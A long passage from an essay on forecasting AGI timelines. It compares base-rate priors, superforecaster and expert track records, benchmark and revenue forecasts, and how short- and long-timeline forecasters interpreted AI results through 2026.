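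The unit matters more. Suppose that the computing power behind the largest AI systems has doubled 50 times since 1956 and will double another 20 times in the next ten years. Those ten years are only a seventh as long as the history so far, but they contain two-fifths as many doublings. If each doubling counts as an attempt, Laplace's rule gives 20/71, or 28%. Davidson found the same effect with his lower first-trial probabilities, counting fixed percentage increases in research effort or computing power as attempts. These are his results for AGI by 2036:

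| What counts as an attempt | Low first-trial probability | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| An increase in total research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| An increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combined the three methods, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and got 8%. He admits he set the weights by intuition, and other inputs he considers plausible give anything from 1% to 18%. The odds at the top of that range are about 22 times the odds at the bottom, so two people could use his method on the same history and start even further apart than Ruth and Carl did.

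A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a LessWrong summary of the report, objected that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial", so giving one a probability is useless. Davidson answers that the trials needn't be real, because the formula describes how much total effort AGI might take, and another description would give similar results. This justifies the formula, but a forecaster still needs a basis for the central value of 300.

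Davidson also designed the method to exclude evidence of what AI can do. He imagines someone who has lived in isolation since 1956 and hears only once a year how much effort went into AI and whether AGI exists yet. His 8% is what that person should believe before looking at what AI can do.

### The case for expecting little change

Many sceptics start from a much wider reference class, which is all the dramatic predictions people have ever made. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls this "default scepticism". It is his first argument against what he calls the superintelligence perspective, which combines three predictions: that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable people, and that those systems will transform the world very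 soon after they arrive.

Williams argues that crazy things rarely happen and that this would be the largest and fastest transformation in human history, so the prior should be low. To reach even odds, a person who starts at 1% needs evidence that is about a hundred times as probable if the perspective is true as if it is false. The three predictions also depend on each other. Someone who gives the first a 60% chance, and each of the others a 60% chance if the one before it comes true, gives all three together a 22% chance.

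Williams accepts that AI is progressing rapidly, doesn't expect it to hit a wall, and calls none of the sceptical arguments conclusive. He thinks they show, at most, that the other side is wrong about speed and scale. He also concedes that the other side seems to have forecast capabilities better, and cites a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that has held up well.

A forecaster can't get a number from default scepticism without first deciding what counts as crazy. Dramatic predictions in general have a poor record, but those about AI test scores have recently done well. In *Against “Nothing Ever Happens”*, Zucker accepts that "things continue roughly as they were" is a sensible default for most questions. He thinks it fails when there is no relevant past case, because experts then keep assuming that nothing is happening until the proof is overwhelming.

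Critics note that superforecasters earned the title mostly by answering geopolitical questions in tournaments, such as whether a leader would fall or a treaty would pass by some date. The answer is usually no, so the tournaments rewarded people for expecting little change. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, reviews the research and finds that skill in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to another, but also that experts often forecast badly in their own field.

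### The tournament's first results

The 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other, also lets researchers compare the two groups' accuracy. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

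| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the scores, and the superforecasters underestimated them by more on every test. The experts' forecasts made each outcome between two and four times as probable as the superforecasters' did. If the four outcomes were independent, the combined likelihood ratio in the experts' favour would be about 65. But largely the same advances in language models raised all four scores, so the real ratio may not be far above 3, roughly the average for a single test.

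The tournament's forecasts of spending on AI show how the gap arose. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares them with Epoch's assumptions. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year and the experts by 6% to 20%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. Over ten years, the superforecasters' rates would roughly double or triple spending, while Epoch's would multiply it by between 19 and more than 600.

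On climate technology, expecting little change was more accurate. Both groups were too optimistic, but this time the experts missed by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

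Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

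The no-change rule can't have done well on the AI tests, where scores rose far beyond their 2022 levels. It did well overall because so many of the other questions were about things that barely changed. Equal accuracy over the 38 questions is therefore a poor reason to trust superforecasters and experts equally about AI.

The institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on the distant future to trust. In 2023, when almost none of the questions had an answer yet, it instead measured how well participants predicted each other's forecasts. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who did this well gave lower estimates of long-run risk. But once real outcomes were available, the correlations between accuracy and views on each long-run risk were all close to zero. Very few of the 38 questions were about AI, so this test could easily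 have missed a link between understanding AI and judging its risks.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts cover more areas of AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the AI Digest's survey of 421 people, whom it recruited mainly through X and its monthly newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. In his October 2026 review, Todd scored his own and others' forecasts, including those of members of the LEAP panel, which he had joined in August 2025.

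| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI Digest's survey, for the end of 2025 (medians)* | | |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30 billion |
| *Todd's own forecasts, for the end of 2026* | | |
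| FrontierMath | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| *LEAP's superforecasters, for the end of 2026* | | |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

(Revenue figures are annualised.)

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most of the panel's. The people in the AI Digest's survey mostly didn't underestimate AI on benchmarks, although Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated it. The respondents' mistake was about revenue, where only 58% of the 80% intervals they gave contained the right answer. Cotra, who came third, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of the usual complaint that AI does well on tests but is of little use.

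A few forecasters instead expected faster progress than occurred. Todd thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project judged that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace described in its own scenario. By August 2026 it put the figure at 70% to 90%.

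Extending a trend also takes judgment. In early 2025 AI had been improving faster for about a year, and Todd couldn't tell whether this would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misjudged what a steady trend looks like on a benchmark. If a score has doubled from 10% to 20% in a year, two forecasters may extend the same trend differently. One adds another 10 points and predicts 30%, while the other doubles the score again and predicts 40%. Todd now thinks doubling is closer to how scores rise when they are low.

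Forecasters can also overreact to a single data point. In the AI Digest's survey, people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model gave forecasts for FrontierMath that were far too low, and those who answered afterwards gave forecasts that were somewhat too high. The median forecast of 40% was accurate, perhaps partly because the two errors cancelled out.

The worst miss was in AI Impacts' latest survey, where the median forecast for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, AI produced a computer-checked proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Some experts in LEAP's 2025 survey came closer. The most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

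Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This does little to favor one camp over the other, because people with short timelines mostly predicted it too.

### When superforecasters expect more than experts

Superforecasters sometimes expect faster change than experts. In LEAP's 2026 survey, their median date for AGI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. They also gave an earlier date on a nearer-term question. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

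Superforecasters also expected more from AI in their own line of work than experts or the public did. On ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat them by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The experts said 2030 and the public 2033.

All three groups probably expected slower progress than occurred, and extending the trend in a straight line did better. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best AI model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. AI was improving by about 0.016 a year, which would close the gap in about 15 months, and the institute projected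 a tie for late 2026. By July 2026 the tie had probably happened, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on an estimate of how they would have done since.

Superforecasters may have learned from their earlier misses, or the 60 on LEAP may differ from those who entered the tournament. Either way, people who are good at forecasting geopolitics don't always expect little change from AI, even though they did in 2022. The split between superforecasters and experts is also no longer a proxy for the split between long and short timelines.

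### From benchmarks to AGI

Epoch AI also checked whether people with short timelines had predicted benchmarks better than people with long ones. Scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.01 and the rest averaged 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

Epoch AI explains this with the example of Lifland and Erdil. They differ importantly over how far benchmarks show progress towards AGI, so Erdil can predict a rapid rise in scores and still expect AGI decades later. The same kind of background belief divided Jane and Hugh, and predicting scores correctly doesn't test that belief. The survey included few people like Erdil, though. Nine in ten respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, so most of the "long" group still expected them within about fifteen years.

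How much a bad record should matter therefore depends on why a forecaster's timeline is long. Someone who gave a late date because AI would struggle with hard mathematics no longer has that reason and should move to an earlier date. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a slow transformation because organizations change slowly, and benchmark scores are barely relevant to that argument. Fast-growing revenue is more relevant because customers are paying for something they use, though that is still a long way from replacing most workers.

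The same applies to a good record. Suppose someone trusts an early forecaster and a late one equally, and the early one's benchmark predictions then turn out to have given three times as much probability to what happened. If skill with benchmarks carried over fully to AGI dates, trust in the early forecaster should rise from 50% to 75%. If there is only an even chance that it carries over at all, trust should rise to about 63%. That shift matters, but it wouldn't be enough to make Erdil and Kokotajlo agree.

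Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, and nobody has yet scored a forecast of AGI itself. The tournament included a close substitute, a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour. If he doesn't, as both groups expect, it will be less than 1.1 in the superforecasters' favour.

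## Reactions to events: the same AI results read in two ways

Jane, Hugh and the benchmark score they interpreted differently are made up. Real forecasters have argued about many results since 2024, and five come up repeatedly: the growth of METR's time horizon, the release of GPT-5, the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, the signs that AI is speeding up AI research, and the absence so far of any large effect on the economy. People with short and long timelines mostly agree about what happened in each case but disagree about what it means for when AGI will arrive. The background belief responsible for the disagreement can usually be found.

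### The growth of METR's time horizon

Early in 2024, the best AI models had a 50% time horizon of about four minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. By May 2026, the newest models were becoming too capable for the test, and METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Williams points out that the horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, but every three or four months since 2024.

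The AI Futures Project extrapolates this trend. In April 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that he did so partly because METR's improved set of tasks showed a faster trend and the newest models fit that trend. Small changes like this add up because it takes a little over nine doublings to get from the Mythos preview's three hours at 80% success to a full working year, which Kokotajlo now requires for an Automated Coder. That is about three years at four months per doubling, and more than five years at seven.

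In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that the recent leaps are concentrated in mathematics and coding, where a model can attempt a problem repeatedly, check the answer and learn from whatever worked. To learn to run a café this way, an AI would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

METR concedes much of this. Its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, AI agents do worse on messier ones, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The human completion times for its longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

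In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside the companies to estimate how far AI's performance in real work lags behind its benchmark results. He put the best models of September 2026 at 26.7 hours on METR's scale, at 80% success, but his figures imply only about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When he used the models that the two companies had reported on, the benchmark figures were still 33 and 41 times the real-work figures. Critics objected to the way he converted other benchmark scores into METR's measure, and suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of both companies.

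A ratio of 33 is about five doublings. If that ratio is right and AI improves at real work as fast as it does on METR's tasks, its performance on real work is only about 20 months behind, and Kokotajlo's dates need a modest correction. METR's findings of similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels, support this reading. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. If he is right, adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether the gap is widening, but further measurements of growth in the horizon on real work could help.

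The rise in METR's own measure was only weak evidence against Ord's argument, which allows for the trend to continue perfectly.

### GPT-5

The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought GPT-5 was a much smaller advance than earlier models that had shocked people. In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* (2025), he recalled that GPT-4 had aced a bar exam and that o3's first benchmark results had gone well beyond expectations.

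Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had said beforehand that the release of GPT-5 would be a good moment to reconsider his timeline. He had thought AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by then, but it had reached little more than two hours. He cut his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He lowered his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. In a comment on Redwood Research's blog, he explained that most of the change came from 2025 as a whole and that GPT-5 was just the occasion for writing it up.

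His odds of automation by 2029 fell by a factor of 1.9, and his odds of automation by 2033 fell by a factor of 1.2. So he treated the year's results as nearly twice as likely if automation would not arrive by 2029 as if it would, but as only weak evidence about 2033. That seems right in principle, because a year without a leap rules out some of the fastest paths and barely affects the slower ones.

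For the same reason, people with longer timelines had little to revise. Patel, then closer to that side, had been arguing that models were less productive because they learned poorly on the job, and a modest new model fitted that view.

How much GPT-5 can tell us about AI progress also depends on whether a product reveals what a company can build. One reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that OpenAI had wanted the smallest model that would match its competitors, because small models are cheap to run. If so, an unimpressive release would reflect OpenAI's business priorities rather than the limits of what it could build.

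Greenblatt's revision looks worse in hindsight. He expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years, but it doubled faster. He had wondered whether the quick progress of 2025 was mostly a one-off jump when o3 arrived. Epoch AI found both a jump and a lasting speedup, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. The evidence in August 2025 was mixed, though, so he may have read it correctly at the time.

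### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Patel recalls that three years earlier, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers.

Patel's case for short timelines rests heavily on these results. The argument is roughly that AI has done so well in mathematics because proofs can be checked, and because a machine can be very persistent and connect ideas from distant fields. It has done much less to create new theories, which is a serious gap for mathematicians because they value theories more than long lists of settled conjectures. AI companies have the opposite priorities. They want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or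 the model smarter, and they can measure that. Answering thousands of small questions would be worth far more to them than to mathematicians, so Patel expects the skills AI already has to count for more in AI research.

Patel's main historical example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which appeared in 2017. He reports an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that someone could have invented it two years sooner, because researchers had already identified its key component. A machine that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have found it.

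In an essay that Patel quotes, Ord grants that AI is starting to automate proof, but sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel responds that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Both are right on these points, but they disagree about whether AI research needs the missing abilities. Ord thinks it does, because researchers have to choose which experiments to run, and he suspects that progress depends on occasional deep ideas, such as treating intelligence as compression. Calculators took over arithmetic and left mathematicians plenty to do, and he expects that AI will again turn out to have further skills to master.

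A critic, Cindy Wu, put a related objection to Patel. She argued that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He also suggested measuring how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or testing whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He cited his own study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and that most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating it artificially, neither of which takes expertise outside machine learning.

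That answers part of Wu's objection. It shows that AI researchers have had useful things to measure so far, but not that improving on those measures will produce an AI that can run a café.

A little direct evidence on this point comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which evaluated models on work relevant to AI research, including some tasks that call for judgment. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the failures. Designing a test is very close to what Wu called the hard part, so these results favour her and Ord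 for now. But by 2025 models were often good at tasks on which they had scored zero in 2023, and Patel could fairly say that one round of results shows only where the models stood that autumn.

The proofs were astonishing but a weak test of timelines, because both camps had thought them unlikely. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics even gave AI a better chance of solving a famous problem by 2030 than the concerned group did. The proofs are strong evidence for early AGI only to someone who already thinks, as Patel does, that AI research is a lot like proving theorems.

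### AI that speeds up AI research

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (central estimate 1.9 times, 95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

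Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, called it the most important news about AI risk in years. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the rate of progress doubles, researchers must have sped up by much more. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If each previously supplied half of it and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better methods must arrive three times as fast for the total to double.

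Finding those methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times as much. She then raises this to about ten, because good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used the easy ones. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a figure of about 12. Cotra writes that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

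The AI Futures Project reacted almost as strongly. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, and within a week they moved their dates earlier.

The estimate is less solid than these reactions suggest. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the main graph and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as a single jump with no change of pace, but thinks the unreleased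 models rule that out.

Readers also can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR warns in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Doubt about METR's judgment weakens the evidence more than one might expect. If, to use invented figures, a real doubling caused by AI had a 40% chance if AGI is near and 10% if it isn't, seeing one would carry a likelihood ratio of 4. But if METR would report a doubling 90% of the time when it was real and 30% of the time when it wasn't, the chance of such a report would be 54% if AGI is near and 36% if it isn't, and the ratio would drop to 1.5. Someone who trusts METR's judgment completely will therefore react very differently to the same report than someone who doubts it this much.

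Later in November, OpenAI published a second piece of evidence, its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026) found that, across 13 models, the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. At the new rate, progress that used to take four years takes about seven months.

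*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation than AI improving itself. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem around March 2026, so two years of ordinary human research produced gains all at once. gw doesn't claim this is certain, only that other explanations should have to be better than this one. The record alone can't show which explanation is right.

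Loss is also an incomplete measure. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's own curve and noted that loss leaves out the later stage of training, when models learn to solve problems and write code. Broader indexes of ability didn't show the same break as OpenAI's loss. The Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis for this mismatch, which is that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

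People with long timelines can accept much of this evidence. Tadepalli did, and objected only to the jump from automated research to superintelligence. Ord had said in July that AI might speed up research for a while before rising complexity flattened progress again. Erdil published his estimate of a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity three weeks after METR's assessment, which evidently hadn't persuaded him. Their disagreement with Cotra and Kokotajlo is about whether a speed-up compounds, and one year of faster progress is too short to test that.

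Still, this was probably the most diagnostic of the five. It bears directly on self-improvement, where the camps differ most, and its size surprised even Kokotajlo. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

### An economy that looks much the same

Neither camp thinks AI had transformed GDP or employment by late 2026, but the leading AI companies' combined revenue was growing faster each year. Excluding Google's Gemini, it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026). Still, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $100 billion a year by July, roughly a third of one percent of the American economy.

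Narayanan and Kapoor expected something like this, since slow organizational change is the core of their view. Ord adds that even a superintelligence might at first resemble a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. It could lack tacit knowledge, relationships and experience of rare events. He thinks it might take from six months to 20 years to catch up with senior staff, depending on the job.

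Patel expected it too. He says current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. He thinks this matters little for timelines, because AI only has to become good at AI research, a tiny part of the economy, and the systems that research produces will be able to do the rest. If he is right, the economy could look ordinary until about a year before AI can do nearly everything.

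The two sides therefore disagree about the order of events. Patel thinks general ability can come first and economic change later. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has to learn much of what it needs from being put to use, so ability and economic change have to advance together. An ordinary economy in 2026 is about equally likely on either view, so it is almost no evidence for one over the other.

The economic evidence will eventually become more informative. If revenue kept growing 8-fold a year, $100 billion in July 2026 would become $6.4 trillion by July 2028, about a fifth of American GDP. Even the 3.2-fold growth of 2024 would take it to $1 trillion. Lifland and colleagues now use revenue, along with how much AI speeds up programmers, to forecast the Automated Coder. A long stall in revenue would count against their forecasts, while today's GDP figures don't.

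### Who moved, and what would move them next

Only the mathematical results clearly changed views in both camps, and they did so more on what AI can do than on when AGI will arrive. Patel moved to short timelines partly because of them. Williams fully accepts the proofs but remains sceptical that progress will be fast.

Three of the results mainly changed the forecasts of people with short timelines. Kokotajlo moved his dates earlier because of METR's time horizon, Greenblatt moved his later because of GPT-5 and the rest of 2025, and the whole AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again because of the assessment of Anthropic. Both camps fit the lack of visible economic change into their existing views without revising their forecasts.

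Long-timeline writers can reasonably react less to new results than short-timeline writers do. A forecast of AGI in 2028 depends on what happens this year, so nearly every result bears on it, while a forecast of 2040 usually depends on obstacles that AI hasn't reached yet, which most results don't bear on. But long-timeline writers should then tell readers what would count against their forecasts.

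Some have said what evidence would change their minds. Narayanan would change his if he saw a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. Ord's argument would lose one of its main supports if an AI founded a fruitful new field of mathematics or had an idea on the scale of the ones he lists. He would move toward longer timelines if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, because better algorithms alone may not be enough.

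Among forecasters with short timelines, the AI Futures Project has committed itself to the most claims. It expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In February 2026, it calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote that if nobody at the AI companies thought automated coding was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. They were right to state how the opposite evidence would have counted.

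In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three AI researchers what the most likely technical reason would be if 2036 came without superintelligence. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that AI might master everything people can put into a benchmark but fail to transfer it to the real world, though he thought this unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that each new model amazes people and then starts to feel dumb after a month or so, and that this cycle might repeat more times than anyone expects.

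The AI Futures Project's forecast could prove badly wrong by the end of 2027. Ord's forecast, whose interval spans a century, can't fail in the same way until well into the 2030s unless a breakthrough arrives early.

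## Recorded debates: beliefs that come in bundles

A forecaster's date for AGI usually follows from beliefs about how general current methods are, whether AI can speed up AI research without more computing power, and how fast the economy takes up new technology. It also depends on how far the forecaster trusts a long argument with a strange conclusion. People tend to hold particular answers to these questions together, as a "worldview bundle". Debates reveal these bundles better than most surveys because participants have to defend the beliefs behind their dates.

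One of these beliefs can determine which numbers a forecaster looks at. In an essay arguing for timelines of several decades, Epoch AI extends the trend in AI revenue, preferably Nvidia's, to the level that full automation of remote work would imply. American jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year, so a naive worldwide figure is about $30 trillion. That is 300 times what OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in by July 2026. Revenue would reach that level in about five years at the 3.2-fold annual growth of 2024, or in 19 years at 35% a year. But Patel thinks general ability can come before economic change, so he has no reason to wait for revenue to reach $30 trillion.

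### Three forecasters in 2023

In the dialogue that Habryka organized, Erdil began by saying that he generally distrusted arguments that imply wild conclusions. He saw no reason to trust his own reasoning as much as Kokotajlo and Cotra seemed to trust theirs. He had once accepted an evolution-based estimate of the computing power AGI might need, and later noticed that it left out a correction. The correction turned out not to matter, but it could have. Kokotajlo replied that how wild a conclusion seems is a poor guide to the truth compared with models and debates.

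Humans evolved to hunt on the savannah and can now run companies. Neither Erdil nor Cotra expected AI to become that good at learning unfamiliar skills within a few years. For Erdil, this was a main reason to doubt that AI would speed up research much. Cotra thought developers could get around this limitation by training AI directly on AI research. They disagreed about whether AI research requires the ability to learn unfamiliar skills, and her median timeline was 13 years while his was 40.

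Kokotajlo then described a scenario in stages, from a better chatbot in early 2024 to superintelligence in late 2026. Each of them estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 if events had followed the scenario up to a given stage:

| Events so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the stages | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Stage 2: people rave about a general-purpose AI agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
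| Stage 4: millions treat AI as a coworker, and it reportedly doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Stage 5: AI does nearly all of one company's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

All three would have interpreted the events up to stage 4 in much the same way. Kokotajlo's odds rise 9-fold, Cotra's 12-fold and Erdil's about 7-fold, so most of the gap between them at that point comes from their starting odds.

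Stage 5 roughly doubles the odds for Kokotajlo and Cotra but multiplies Erdil's by 44. Erdil assumed that an AI able to do nearly all the work of an AI company would already be AGI. He said that if it could do the research but not the company's other work, he might raise his 30% only slightly or not at all. His reaction to Stage 5 therefore depended on whether skill at research implies general ability, which the scenario left open.

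### The same argument three years later

In 2023, Erdil described a typical future in which AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in about five years and a single AI company would earn around $30 billion a year in about ten. Both happened within three years. In 2025, before the gold medal, he shortened his median timeline from 40 years to 30, and he discussed a similar figure in an interview with Patel. He explained that reasoning and revenue had exceeded his expectations, while AI's ability to act independently and stay coherent over long tasks was improving roughly on trend. Reasoning and revenue mattered less to his timeline than those abilities did.

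Kokotajlo later judged that the world had roughly reached stage 4, a few months behind schedule. Erdil did not think there was a 30% chance of superintelligence within the next few years. He couldn't remember how he had read the description of stage 4, and inferred that he must have imagined something more impressive. That is plausible, because participants had complained at the time that the stages were vague, but this explanation also let him keep his view by changing what the test meant after seeing the result. Kokotajlo's estimate was also lower than the 90% he had given for stage 4. In November 2026, his team gave only a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

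In their November conversation with Patel, Erdil said he and Kokotajlo differed mainly on the chance of a software-only singularity within three years, which was 10–20% for him and over 50% for Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's estimate rests on a claim he made in 2023, while working at OpenAI, that AI engineers could make research there about ten times faster without more chips.

Kokotajlo argued in 2026 that AI would probably fully automate AI research in 2027, that progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and that AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would disappear fairly quickly. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to be very confident that this feedback loop would last long. Three years of results had brought him closer to Kokotajlo's view of what AI could do, but hadn't tested that part of the argument.

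Erdil also expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam. In 2023 he said he would shorten his timeline substantially, bringing it closer to Cotra's, if an AI learned an unfamiliar kind of game within about an hour of play. The two statements are compatible, because an AI trained on thousands of games might beat nearly every game on Steam without being able to learn an unfamiliar kind quickly. Whether such a result should change Erdil's mind therefore depends on how the AI was trained.

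### AI 2027 and normal technology

In July 2025, people from both sides of a wider dispute spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then brought three *AI 2027* authors (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen) together with Narayanan and Kapoor. They set out their shared views that November in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

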